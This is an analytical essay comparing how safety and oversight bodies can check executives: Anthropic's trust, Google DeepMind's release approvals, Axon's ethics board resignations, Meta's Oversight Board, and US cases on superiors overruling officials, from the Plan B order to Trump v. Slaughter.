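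Sharma suggests that before each launch, boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay and find out whether it would cause a financial crisis. A rough estimate is possible for Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so its operating costs were about $17.5 billion. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. It could therefore survive a whole quarter without any revenue, and delaying one model would cost far less than that. Anthropic is unlikely to be forced to release any single model for financial reasons, although several delays in a row might put it in that position, given the payments due in later years.

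But the structure protects the founders from investors much more than it limits the founders' own power. Dario Amodei makes the final decision on releases together with the Responsible Scaling Officer. If Kaplan still holds that post, both are members of Founder LLC. Daniela Amodei runs the company with her brother and chairs the board that supervises him. Each founder's Class A holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so a halt that moved the share price by 10 percent would change the holding's value by about $2 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. The pledge weakens their personal financial motive, but a founder who wants to give away as much as possible still benefits from a high share price.

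Anthropic answers in the filing that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together and built a company around safety research, which gives the statement some weight. But it is an argument for trusting these seven people, and a check on executives is most useful when that trust proves misplaced.

The safety and risk committee adds little in its present form. It has only two members, so a disagreement between them produces no decision. One of them, Narasimhan, also runs one of the world's largest drug companies. That gives him useful experience of holding back products that have not passed their trials, but it leaves him limited time to study Anthropic's models.

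The trustees' backgrounds are also a concern. Anthropic says the trust has expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In July 2026 it had four members, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, comes from global health, and Richard Fontaine from national security. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was a justice of the California Supreme Court and later president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. With the fifth seat open, the four trustees could split evenly if they decide by majority.

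None of the four made a career in technical AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body and "not an AI safety body". This is broadly fair, though Cuéllar helped lead a 2025 report on frontier AI policy for California. Much of the trust's work also calls for general skills, such as choosing directors, noticing when an executive is evasive and standing firm during a public crisis. Bernanke and Cuéllar plausibly have these skills, which a brilliant researcher may lack. The trustees' limited technical expertise would matter in a case like the dispute over biological tests, where they have to decide whether the worried scientists are right. They can request an outside review, which helps if they ask early enough.

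On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will remain under human control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also reports that he said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. The trust cannot enforce the promise on pacing. Mowshowitz, writing earlier about the prospectus, concluded that apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does. The two positions are compatible if Amodei means that each model will wait for its own safety work while the company keeps up with its rivals overall.

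The balance of power will change once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has ended. The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, and holders of Class A shares will presumably elect the directors whom the trust does not. A hostile investor would need at least two annual elections to replace most of those directors, and the trust would still choose the majority of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Whether it does depends on whether the clause for changing the trust remains in force after the founders' share ends, and on who can use it then. If a supermajority of Class A stock is enough, public investors will have a veto that they lack under the present structure.

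## Advisory and outside boards at Google, Axon and Meta

Anthropic's trust can replace the directors who supervise the chief executive. The bodies that Google, Axon and Meta set up cannot vote on directors, so their influence depends on what each company has agreed to do with their opinions. Google offered to listen to its outside council. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, asked its ethics board for advice on contested products. Meta went furthest by agreeing to follow its Oversight Board's decisions, but only on individual pieces of content and penalties.

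### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council with eight outside members, including a privacy economist, a philosopher and a former US deputy secretary of state. Walker (2019) explained in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would discuss difficult questions under the company's AI Principles, such as facial recognition. Google planned to hold four meetings that year and publish a summary of the discussions. The announcement did not oblige Google to show the council any particular product or to respond to its advice.

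The council collapsed over its membership. One member, Kay Coles James, was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 1 April, Google employees began circulating a petition for her removal, citing her comments about transgender people and immigration (Becker's Hospital Review, *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*). The Register (2019) reported almost 2,500 signatures. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy economist, had already resigned on 30 March, saying the council was not the right forum for him to do this work. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, said he had not known in advance who the other members would be. He backed the campaign against James but did not resign.

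Google dissolved the council on 4 April, apparently before it had met. It did so in an editor's note at the top of the blog post that had announced the council.

The council never gave any advice, so nobody can tell whether Google would have followed it. Google had a reasonable case for including a conservative, because a panel that only its own staff found acceptable would have had little credibility with half the country. But Google had chosen all eight members itself, and they had no common position to defend when the criticism came. The petition was a bigger problem than Acquisti's resignation, which removed only one of the eight members, because Google needed the people who signed it.

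### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

DeepMind's founders had wanted something much stronger than an advisory council. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, and the founders later spent years negotiating for more autonomy. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report, says one of their ideas was to adopt a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. In April 2021 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder and the chief executive, told staff that the negotiations were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

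Only Google could grant what DeepMind's founders were asking for, because a parent company that owns all of a subsidiary's shares can normally choose its directors and rewrite its constitution. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set up their structures while they still controlled their organisations, and investors could accept the terms or stay away. DeepMind's founders had already sold their company. They could still threaten to leave, but leaving would have meant abandoning the laboratory they wanted to protect.

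Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of DeepMind in August 2026 and became its chairman, as Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Google did not appoint a new chief executive. Instead, Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president who reports directly to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

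Both descriptions can be accurate, because this autonomy is a management arrangement that Pichai can change. But the reshuffle removed one possible obstacle. Objections from DeepMind's safety staff used to go to a chief executive who had once tried to limit Google's control and might have raised them with Pichai. Kavukcuoglu could also raise them, but he lacks the chief executive title and a founder's standing.

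### Who approves a Gemini release

Google DeepMind's safety rules used to name the bodies that approve plans for dangerous models. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in February 2025, set danger thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). One was the ability to give significant help to a poorly resourced person planning a mass-casualty attack. When tests showed a model nearing a threshold, staff would draw up a response plan. The plan needed approval from "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The words "such as" let Google use a different body.

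Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April 2026, names no councils. Google DeepMind still listed it as the newest version in late July 2026. Under the framework, a model that has reached a threshold may go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The same rule covers high-risk uses inside Google if the model could greatly speed up AI research or undermine human control. Covering internal use is a strength, since OpenAI's safety committee has no equally clear power over it.

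The framework's governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures" but does not describe those procedures. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research group GovAI welcomes most of the update but objects that it does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

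Google's *Progress Report* (2026) identifies a Launch Review forum at DeepMind that "approves model releases". It also describes an AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. The council only makes recommendations, so it cannot decide whether a model is released. The Launch Review forum can, and it seems to consist of employees, although Google does not appear to have published the forum's membership or voting rule.

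Company employees run both DeepMind councils. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a web page from before the reshuffle, the chief operating officer and a vice president chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which advised research and product teams. Co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council.

If the Launch Review forum's authority comes from management, Pichai can presumably reverse its refusal to approve a Gemini model, unless Alphabet's board has reserved that decision for itself. No public document shows that it has. The board could also overrule Pichai, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes and so can choose its directors.

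Pichai might not need to overrule anyone, because Google, like OpenAI, decides for itself which new versions need a full assessment. It requires a new assessment only if it finds meaningful new capabilities or better performance and believes the change could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. For misuse risks, Google may also consider that competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic needs the trust's approval to rely heavily on a similar argument, whereas at Google the same unnamed "function" that approves the release decides how much the argument counts.

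Internal reviewers have an advantage over an outside board because they can see tests as they happen and speak to the engineers every day. They may have stopped launches that the public never heard about, but a late release is poor evidence that they intervened. Gemini 3.5 Pro, for example, missed three release deadlines in 2026, and the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed Google's failure to prioritise coding ability.

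### Axon's ethics board and the armed drones

Axon set up an AI ethics board of outside experts on policing, technology and civil liberties in 2018. The board could only advise, but Axon sometimes followed its advice. In 2019 it recommended against putting face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell the technology at that time.

Axon later asked the board about a limited pilot program for a drone that carried a Taser, which police would use only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In the spring of 2022 the board voted eight to four against the program. The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they were also working on a report about the controls a responsible program would need.

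On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, while police waited for more than an hour before confronting him. On 2 June Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools. Human operators would control them remotely and, he hoped, disable an attacker within 60 seconds. Smith argued that American politics was deadlocked over guns and that a non-lethal device could save lives in the meantime. He also said he wanted a public debate before Axon built a product.

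Board members had pleaded with the company not to make the announcement. They objected publicly the same day, pointing out that they had considered a small trial by police but had never reviewed a plan to put the drones in schools and let people other than police operate them.

Axon paused the project on Sunday 5 June. On Monday nine of the twelve members announced their resignations. They accused the company of trading on the tragedy and said the drones had no realistic chance of solving mass shootings. Smith regretted that they had left before he could address their questions. He described the school drone as an idea still a long way from being a product.

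Smith broke no rule that the board could enforce. He was entitled to reject its advice and go ahead with the police pilot, but he instead bypassed the board by announcing a larger project for schools that it had not assessed. He could reasonably say in his defence that four members had supported the pilot, that the announcement did not put drones in classrooms, and that the public debate he wanted did take place. But he could have had that debate a few weeks later, after the board had finished its report.

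### When resignation works

Advisers with no vote and no right to sue have little to bargain with except the ability to leave and explain why. A company that appoints well-known advisers benefits from their reputations, and if they leave because it ignored them, it has to answer questions from customers, regulators and its own staff.

The circumstances at Axon favoured the advisers. Nine people left together, so the company couldn't easily dismiss their complaint as one member's unhappiness. They could explain their objections without revealing secrets. Axon also sells mainly to police departments, whose budgets depend on elected officials, so a public accusation from policing experts could have hurt sales. Most importantly, no drones were in use yet, so Smith could stop with little disruption.

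The effect of the resignations is less clear. Axon announced the pause a day before the nine published their statement, but Smith knew about at least some of the resignations, because his own statement mentioned members who were withdrawing. He also faced heavy public criticism. The resignations probably helped, though the pause might have come without them.

Individual resignations at Google had less effect. In April 2026 the company signed a contract that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan reported that more than 580 employees asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had spent over two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June after trying for months to change the policy from within, including by trying to enlist Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Google does not appear to have changed the contract in response. It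 had already signed, several competitors had made similar deals, and Turner was an employee whose name the company had not used to reassure anyone.

Concessions won by protest may not last. After a backlash over Project Maven, an earlier defence contract, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the promise from its AI Principles in February 2025. Axon set up a new advisory council after the resignations and in 2023 bought Sky-Hero, a maker of small drones for police and military use. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. Axon could argue that the technology had improved since the board's 2019 advice, but the members who had resigned could dispute that only as outsiders.

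Resignation is therefore most useful as a threat. Once advisers resign, they lose access to the company's plans, and the company can replace them with people less likely to object.

### How Meta bound itself

Meta, then called Facebook, built a much stronger body, the Oversight Board, to judge what users may post. A charter published in September 2019 sets out the board's powers, and more detailed bylaws govern its procedures. The company created an irrevocable trust with $130 million and later added $150 million. The trust owns a separate company that employs the board's staff and pays its members. Meta cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, but it decides whether to contribute more when the money runs out.

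Meta helped choose the first members of its Oversight Board, and the trustees formally appoint them. The trustees may remove members for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they decide cases. Changing the charter requires agreement from Meta, the trustees and a majority of the Oversight Board. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls a majority of its shareholder votes, but that does not entitle him to dismiss a member under the charter.

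Most cases come from users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process, though Meta can also refer cases. The board chooses a few dozen a year from an enormous number of appeals. If it orders Meta to restore or remove a post, Meta must comply within seven days unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also apply the ruling to identical posts in similar circumstances where this is technically and operationally feasible. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies, but Meta only has to consider them and reply publicly.

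Meta probably kept control of its policies because a binding ruling on them could change how its products work for billions of people, while a binding ruling on one post has almost no effect on the company.

### Trump's suspension

The board's most famous case concerned a decision by Zuckerberg. On 7 January 2021, the day after a mob attacked the US Capitol, he announced that Facebook was suspending Donald Trump's accounts indefinitely. Two weeks later the company referred the suspension to the board.

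On 5 May the board ruled that Facebook had been right to restrict Trump's accounts, because his posts during the attack had praised people engaged in violence. But Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension. The board gave the company six months to choose a penalty consistent with its rules for other users. It refused to choose one itself, reasoning that Facebook was trying to avoid its responsibility.

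In June 2021 Facebook set Trump's suspension at two years, counted from that January, and published rules for penalising public figures during unrest. It restored his accounts in early 2023. The ruling made the chief executive replace an open-ended punishment with a fixed one and explain it, but the company still decided how long the suspension would last.

The case also showed how much the board depended on Facebook for evidence. The board asked 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven and answered two only in part. Some of the unanswered questions were about whether the design of Facebook's products had spread Trump's posts more widely. The board could criticise these refusals in its decision, but it could not force the company to answer.

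### The 2025 change of policy

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. Meta also relaxed its rules on hateful speech, particularly about immigration and gender, and reduced its automatic enforcement against less serious violations. Meta had not asked the board for a formal opinion on these changes, and the charter did not require it to.

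The board's first public reaction was cautious and partly welcoming. It was much more critical that April, when it issued its first decisions on the new policies. It said Meta had acted hastily and outside its usual procedure, and had published nothing about any prior assessment of the effects on human rights. It recommended, among other things, that Meta assess those effects and report on them regularly. In the same decisions, it ordered the removal of three posts that had supported violence during riots in Britain, and allowed two disputed videos about transgender people to stay up.

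Meta had to obey those rulings, but it did not have to restore its old policies. The board considers human rights principles as well as Meta's rules, so a policy change does not fully determine its later decisions. Still, Zuckerberg could change the treatment of millions of posts in one morning without defying a ruling. The board's binding power had worked as the charter set out, but it did not cover the policy change, which was the most important decision.

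The answers to the six questions show how far apart the designs are.

| Question | Google's Launch Review forum | Axon's ethics board in 2022 | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which instrument grants the power? | Apparently internal rules | Axon's own arrangements | The charter and bylaws, supported by a trust |
| Decide, delay or advise? | Decide, within management | Advise | Decide single cases; advise on policy |
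| Who judges what falls within it? | Google's managers, as far as is known | In practice, the chief executive | The board chooses cases within limits set by the charter |
| Who can reverse a decision? | Probably the chief executive or Alphabet's board | The chief executive can ignore it | Nobody at Meta, though Meta can change its policies |
| Who can remove members or rewrite the grant? | Probably management | Axon | The trustees, for misconduct; charter changes also need the board's agreement |
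| Who can enforce the power? | Management | Nobody; members can resign | Mostly public pressure; perhaps the trust's company, under its contract with Meta |

### What a board for AI releases could copy

The Oversight Board can rule on a deepfake posted on Instagram, but it has no say over whether Meta releases the AI model that made it. A similar body for AI releases could copy the Board's independent funding and its rule against removing members over their decisions. Academics have proposed AI ethics boards with several of these features. An AI company could also promise to answer policy advice publicly by a fixed date, so that advisers would at least have a reply to criticise.

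The procedure would need to change much more. While the Oversight Board considers a case, Meta's original decision usually stays in force, and Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post. A release of model weights cannot be undone in that way, so a board for AI would need the power to hold a release until it had decided. The company would also have to submit every major model automatically, because waiting for user complaints would usually be too late.

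An outside board can decide urgent cases quickly. The Oversight Board normally allows itself about 90 days for a case, which would be hard to accept in a close race between AI companies, but in December 2023 it decided two urgent cases about the war between Israel and Hamas within two weeks. A board that followed a model's testing from the start could probably decide just as quickly once the testing ended.

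The small number of releases is a harder problem. The Oversight Board can choose a few dozen disputes a year and build up precedents, and Meta loses little when it follows an unwelcome ruling. An AI company may release only a few major models a year, and blocking one could cost it billions of dollars. That gives the chief executive a much stronger reason to fight the board or deny it binding power.

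Confidential evidence would also weaken the public pressure on which the Oversight Board relies. Anyone can read a disputed post, or a description of it, and decide whether the board's ruling makes sense. A board that blocked an AI model for giving useful instructions for making a pathogen could not publish those instructions to justify its decision. It would need its own technical staff and a right to see the full test results, since a company could otherwise withhold answers, as Facebook did in the Trump case. Resignations would also be less effective. The nine members who left Axon's board could tell the public exactly what was wrong with the drones, while a member who left an AI board might be able to say only that she had seen something alarming.

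## US government agencies: when a superior may overrule the official named in law

A company can decide for itself whether a safety body may bind its chief executive. In the US government, Congress decides whether an official may bind a superior, and its statutes often name the official who must make a particular judgment, such as whether a drug is safe enough to sell. That official nearly always has a superior who may want a different answer. Courts have ruled on such disputes for decades but have hardly ever ruled on a safety committee inside a company.

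### The Plan B order

Plan B One-Step is a pill that reduces the chance of pregnancy after unprotected sex. In early 2011, American women aged 17 and over could buy it without a prescription, but only at a pharmacy and with proof of age. That February its manufacturer, Teva, asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to remove the age limit, according to *Tummino v. Hamburg*, a case summary by the Center for Reproductive Rights, an advocacy group. FDA staff, including gynaecologists and paediatricians, found that adolescents could use the drug properly without a doctor's help. The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, reviewed the evidence and agreed.

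On 7 December 2011 Kathleen Sebelius, the secretary of health and human services, whose department includes the FDA, ordered FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg to refuse Teva's application to sell the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step without a prescription to girls of any age. Sebelius wrote in a memorandum that Teva's studies did not cover every age at which girls could buy the drug, and that about a tenth of girls begin to menstruate by the age of 11. Hamburg said publicly that she thought the application should be approved, then carried out the order. President Obama endorsed Sebelius's decision the next day.

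Both the secretary and the commissioner, Hamburg, had a claim to the decision. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the secretary carries out the law "through the Commissioner", and the provisions on drug approval refer to the secretary. Hamburg herself said in an interview, quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, that Congress had given the secretary "the actual authority for decision-making in these matters". Edward Korman, a federal trial judge in Brooklyn, read the Act differently in *Tummino v. Hamburg*, his 2013 ruling on the order. He thought Congress had entrusted these decisions primarily to the FDA, and added that the secretary had expressly delegated the authority to the commissioner. Hamburg's reading is closer to the text, although it gives the phrase "through the Commissioner" little effect.

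The plaintiffs, who included women's health groups, teenagers and parents, challenged Sebelius's order indirectly because it concerned Teva's application. The FDA had spent three years considering a citizen petition, a formal request from the public, for wider access to this type of contraceptive, and rejected it five days after her order. Korman had the power to review that rejection. In a later order, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York found that Sebelius's reasoning had compelled the rejection, although the FDA had tried to make it look like an independent decision.

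Korman relied on the principle from *INS v. Yang* (1996) that an agency may openly change a settled policy but may not irrationally depart from one. The FDA normally asked only whether consumers could use a drug safely and effectively without a prescription. It even allowed shops to sell some drugs that were unsafe for children if the label carried a warning. Sebelius had held one of the safest drugs on the list to a stricter standard without explaining why. Korman called her intervention perhaps the most significant departure from FDA practice. He also noted that she had filed no sworn statement about her motives and concluded that they were political. The FDA Law Blog (2013) described the opinion as scathing and said that Korman had accused her of bad faith.

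On 5 April 2013 Korman ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions. He refused to send the question back for another review because, in the words of a later ruling quoted by RAPS, "the FDA is not the problem". In 2009, after finding that the Bush White House had pressed the FDA through the commissioner's office to restrict Plan B, he had returned most of the decision to the agency, partly because it was about to get new leaders.

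The case is weaker authority against overrides than its outcome suggests. According to JURIST's *Increased Access to Emergency Contraception in Tummino is Good Policy* (2013), Korman wrote that it was "hardly clear that the Secretary had the power" to issue the order, and that the order was arbitrary even if she did. He therefore didn't have to decide whether she had that power, and a secretary with better reasons might have won. The government dropped its appeal in June 2013, so no higher court settled the question either.

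The six questions have these answers for the FDA commissioner's power over drugs:

1. Which instrument grants the power? The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, together with the secretary's written delegation.
2. Is it a power to decide, to delay or only to advise? To decide, unless the secretary intervenes.
3. Who judges what falls within the power? The FDA at first, and the courts in a dispute. A manufacturer may not sell a new drug without approval, so it can't lawfully avoid review by keeping the file from the agency.
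4. Who can reverse a decision? The secretary, if Hamburg was right. A court can set aside a decision that lacks adequate reasons.
5. Who can remove the holder or rewrite the grant? The president can dismiss the commissioner, and the secretary can withdraw the delegation. Only Congress can change the Act.
6. Who can enforce the power? People whom the decision affects can sue. The commissioner has no practical way to sue her own secretary.

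### A rule binds its author until he repeals it

An official who delegates a power can usually still use it, but a regulation can prevent this by telling the subordinate to decide independently. In the leading case, *Accardi* (1954), Joseph Accardi was fighting deportation. The attorney general had issued regulations under which the Board of Immigration Appeals used its own discretion in such cases. Accardi alleged that the attorney general had circulated a list of people he wanted to deport, including Accardi, before the board ruled.

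The Supreme Court held that while the regulations remained in force, the attorney general could not "sidestep the Board or dictate its decision in any manner". The regulations did allow him to review the board's decisions, but only after he had let the board reach them.

Accardi won only a chance to prove his allegation, and he failed to prove it. The trial court found that the board had decided for itself, and the Supreme Court accepted that finding in 1955. Pressure is hard to prove when the people who may have felt it still work for the person accused of applying it.

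In October 1973, Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary and its cover-up, was demanding recordings of President Nixon's conversations. A Justice Department regulation allowed Cox's removal only for "extraordinary improprieties", but Nixon ordered his dismissal on 20 October. Attorney General Elliot Richardson resigned rather than carry out the order. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post. Robert Bork, the next in line, dismissed Cox that evening and repealed the regulation three days later.

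In November Gerhard Gesell, a federal trial judge, ruled the dismissal illegal because the regulation was still in force when Cox was fired and nobody had accused him of an extraordinary impropriety. Gesell also found the repeal arbitrary because the department had brought back almost the same regulation within three weeks. But the dismissal had taken effect immediately, Cox did not ask for his job back, and an appeals court later vacated the ruling as moot.

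Protection by regulation worked better for his successor, Leon Jaworski. The new regulation required the president to get the agreement of eight congressional leaders before removing him. When Jaworski went to court for the recordings, Nixon's lawyers argued that judges had no authority to decide a dispute between a president and his subordinate. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court disagreed, because the regulation gave Jaworski the power to bring such a claim. "So long as this regulation is extant it has the force of law," the Court wrote. Nixon handed over the recordings and resigned about two weeks after the ruling.

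The justices acknowledged that the attorney general could have revoked the regulation. If Bork had revoked it on the Saturday morning and dismissed Cox that afternoon, Gesell would have had a much harder case to decide. Rules about an agency's internal organisation generally don't need the public consultation that other regulations require, so a willing official can often repeal one in a day.

The *Accardi* rule requires a superior to repeal the protection openly before acting against it. By 1974, doing so would have been extremely damaging politically for Nixon, since the House of Representatives was already considering impeachment. A superior who faces no such scrutiny can repeal the protection with little more than paperwork.

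### May the president direct, or only oversee?

Many statutes give a decision to "the Secretary" or "the Administrator" and do not mention the president. Scholars disagree about whether a presidential instruction on what to decide legally binds that official or is only advice from someone who can dismiss her.

Elena Kagan, then a Harvard law professor and now a Supreme Court justice, defended the first view in "Presidential Administration" (2001). She argued that Congress knows department heads are the president's subordinates when it gives them powers, so judges should presume that the president may direct them unless the statute indicates otherwise. Kagan thought presidential direction made government more effective and helped voters know whom to blame. Because her presumption was a way of reading statutes, Congress could overcome it by writing a clearer law. She applied the opposite presumption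 to independent agencies, whose leaders Congress had protected from dismissal.

Kevin Stack replied in 2006 that a statute naming only an official gives the decision to her alone. He argued that Congress includes the president explicitly when it wants to, since some statutes give an official a power subject to the president's approval or direction. Those words would add nothing if the president could direct every official anyway.

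Peter Strauss, a Columbia law professor, reached a similar conclusion in "Overseer, or 'The Decider'?" (2007). The Constitution lets the president demand written opinions from department heads about the duties of their offices, which suggests that those duties belong to the department heads. On this view, the president may question an official, argue with her and in most cases dismiss her, but she has to make the decision herself.

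Whether a president may overrule an official or only dismiss her can matter, as Andrew Jackson's fight with the Second Bank of the United States shows. By statute, the treasury secretary decided whether to move the government's deposits out of the bank and had to give Congress his reasons. In 1833 Jackson wanted the deposits moved, but his secretary, William Duane, refused. Jackson dismissed Duane and replaced him with Roger Taney. He got his way within days, but only after a public break with a cabinet officer, and the Senate censured him the following year. Duane might have moved the deposits if he had believed that he was legally bound to obey.

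If Strauss's view also applied one level down, Sebelius could have argued with Hamburg or asked Obama to dismiss her, but could not have ordered the refusal. Korman's comments about whom Congress had entrusted with drug decisions suggest a similar view.

The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which concerned the dismissal of a trade commissioner, has strengthened the argument that the president may direct officials' decisions. The majority wrote that such officers "exercise the President's power, not their own". This reasoning goes further than Kagan's article, because it rests on the Constitution and covers agencies she had treated as an exception. The majority quoted her article to support the point that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over it, though Kagan joined the dissent. But the case decided only that the president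 may dismiss these officials. It did not decide whether he may sign their orders himself, or whether an official's decision is invalid if she makes it against his instructions.

### Protection from dismissal

For ninety years, Congress could limit the president's control over some officials by creating commissions whose members he could dismiss only for reasons listed in law, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving a reason. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the executor, reasoning that the FTC mainly assisted Congress and the courts and so did not exercise the president's power.

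In February 2025 President Trump ordered most independent agencies to submit their significant regulations to the White House for review, as departments such as Health and Human Services had long done. The order also made his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on executive-branch employees. It exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. In March, without alleging any wrongdoing, he dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

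On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. Chief Justice John Roberts held that all of this is executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president alone, and that the president must be able to dismiss his subordinates if he must answer for how they use that power.

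The part of the argument about accountability applies well beyond the FTC. The framers of the Constitution had seen state governors who could act only with the consent of a council, and many disliked the results. Charles Pinckney warned that an able council would thwart the president, and that if the council was weak, "he will shelter himself under their sanction". Either way, the public would struggle to tell who was responsible for a bad decision.

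The three dissenters answered that the Constitution contains no provision on dismissing officials, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), they also predicted chaos, because the majority had left the legal status of many other officials unclear. That criticism seems fair, since dozens of boards have similar protections and the ruling does not settle how far Congress may still protect lower-ranking officers whom department heads appoint. Courts would now probably strike down a law protecting the FDA commissioner from dismissal, because the FDA also issues binding rules and enforces them.

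Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but was uneasy about the consequences. Congress had given these agencies broad powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps only because it expected them to be independent. The president now controls those powers, and he can veto a bill if Congress tries to take them back.

The same day, the Supreme Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). In August 2025 a housing official had accused Lisa Cook, one of its governors, of falsifying mortgage documents before she took office. Trump called on her to resign and dismissed her five days after the accusation became public. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". The government argued that he alone could judge what counted as cause.

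Writing for a five-to-four majority, Roberts rejected this. Courts may review the cause for removal, which must be substantial. He asked whether the cause showed that Cook was unfit for the post or was an excuse to install someone "more congenial". She was also entitled to some explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond by a set deadline, although an exchange of documents might be enough. A court could keep her in office while her case continued, but Slaughter had to stay out of office during hers because the Supreme Court had suspended the order reinstating her.

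Whether Trump had valid cause to dismiss Cook remained open. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the decision the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*. The majority justified the exception on historical grounds, because the First Congress had chartered a national bank with similar independence. The Federal Reserve's independence also has a practical justification, since a president facing an election may want low interest rates now and leave the inflation to a successor. A chief executive under pressure to release a model this quarter has a similar conflict of interest, although the historical argument does not extend to her company's safety committee.

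### How agencies compare with companies

When a statute gives a power to a particular official, her superior cannot take it away without Congress. After *Slaughter*, however, the president can usually choose who holds the power by replacing the official, even where he cannot take the power away. Safety bodies in companies mostly get their powers from the board or the executives they are supposed to check. A certificate of incorporation comes closest to a statute, because the board cannot change it alone.

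The two systems differ more in the duty to give reasons. An agency has to explain a decision when it makes it, and a court can compare the explanation with the agency's earlier decisions. Sebelius lost largely because the FDA had judged other drugs by a different standard. Company directors have to inform themselves before deciding, but they generally don't have to publish an explanation or treat similar products alike. If OpenAI held back one model and released another with the same test results, corporate law would not require it to justify the difference.

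Government disputes also leave a better public record. Hamburg's statement and Sebelius's memorandum set out both sides of the Plan B decision within a day, but the public does not know which models were involved in the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested. This advantage is smaller when pressure is informal. The plaintiffs in the Plan B case sued in January 2005, and it took them until 2009 to get a ruling that the White House had influenced the FDA.

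Teenagers who wanted to buy a contraceptive could challenge the government's decision in court. A teenager harmed by an AI model might sue for the injury, but company law would not let her contest the override that led to the model's release. That right belongs to the company, its stockholders in some cases, and anyone with a suitable contract or supervisory power, such as the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's commitments. An overruled safety official normally cannot sue her superior, whether she works for the government or a company, although some agencies, including NASA, let dissenting staff appeal through a formal process.

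Even with the right to sue, the teenagers waited sixteen months after Sebelius's order for Korman's ruling. In that time, an AI company might release several generations of models. A court can issue an urgent injunction, but only if somebody knows about the dispute early enough to ask for one.

In both government and companies, some of the underlying rules take much longer to change than others. Congress may take years to amend a statute, or never do so, while a secretary can withdraw an internal delegation in an afternoon. Regulations that bind the public usually take months to repeal because the agency must first invite comments. A company's board can rewrite a committee's powers at its next meeting, but changing the certificate of incorporation takes longer because the stockholders must also vote.

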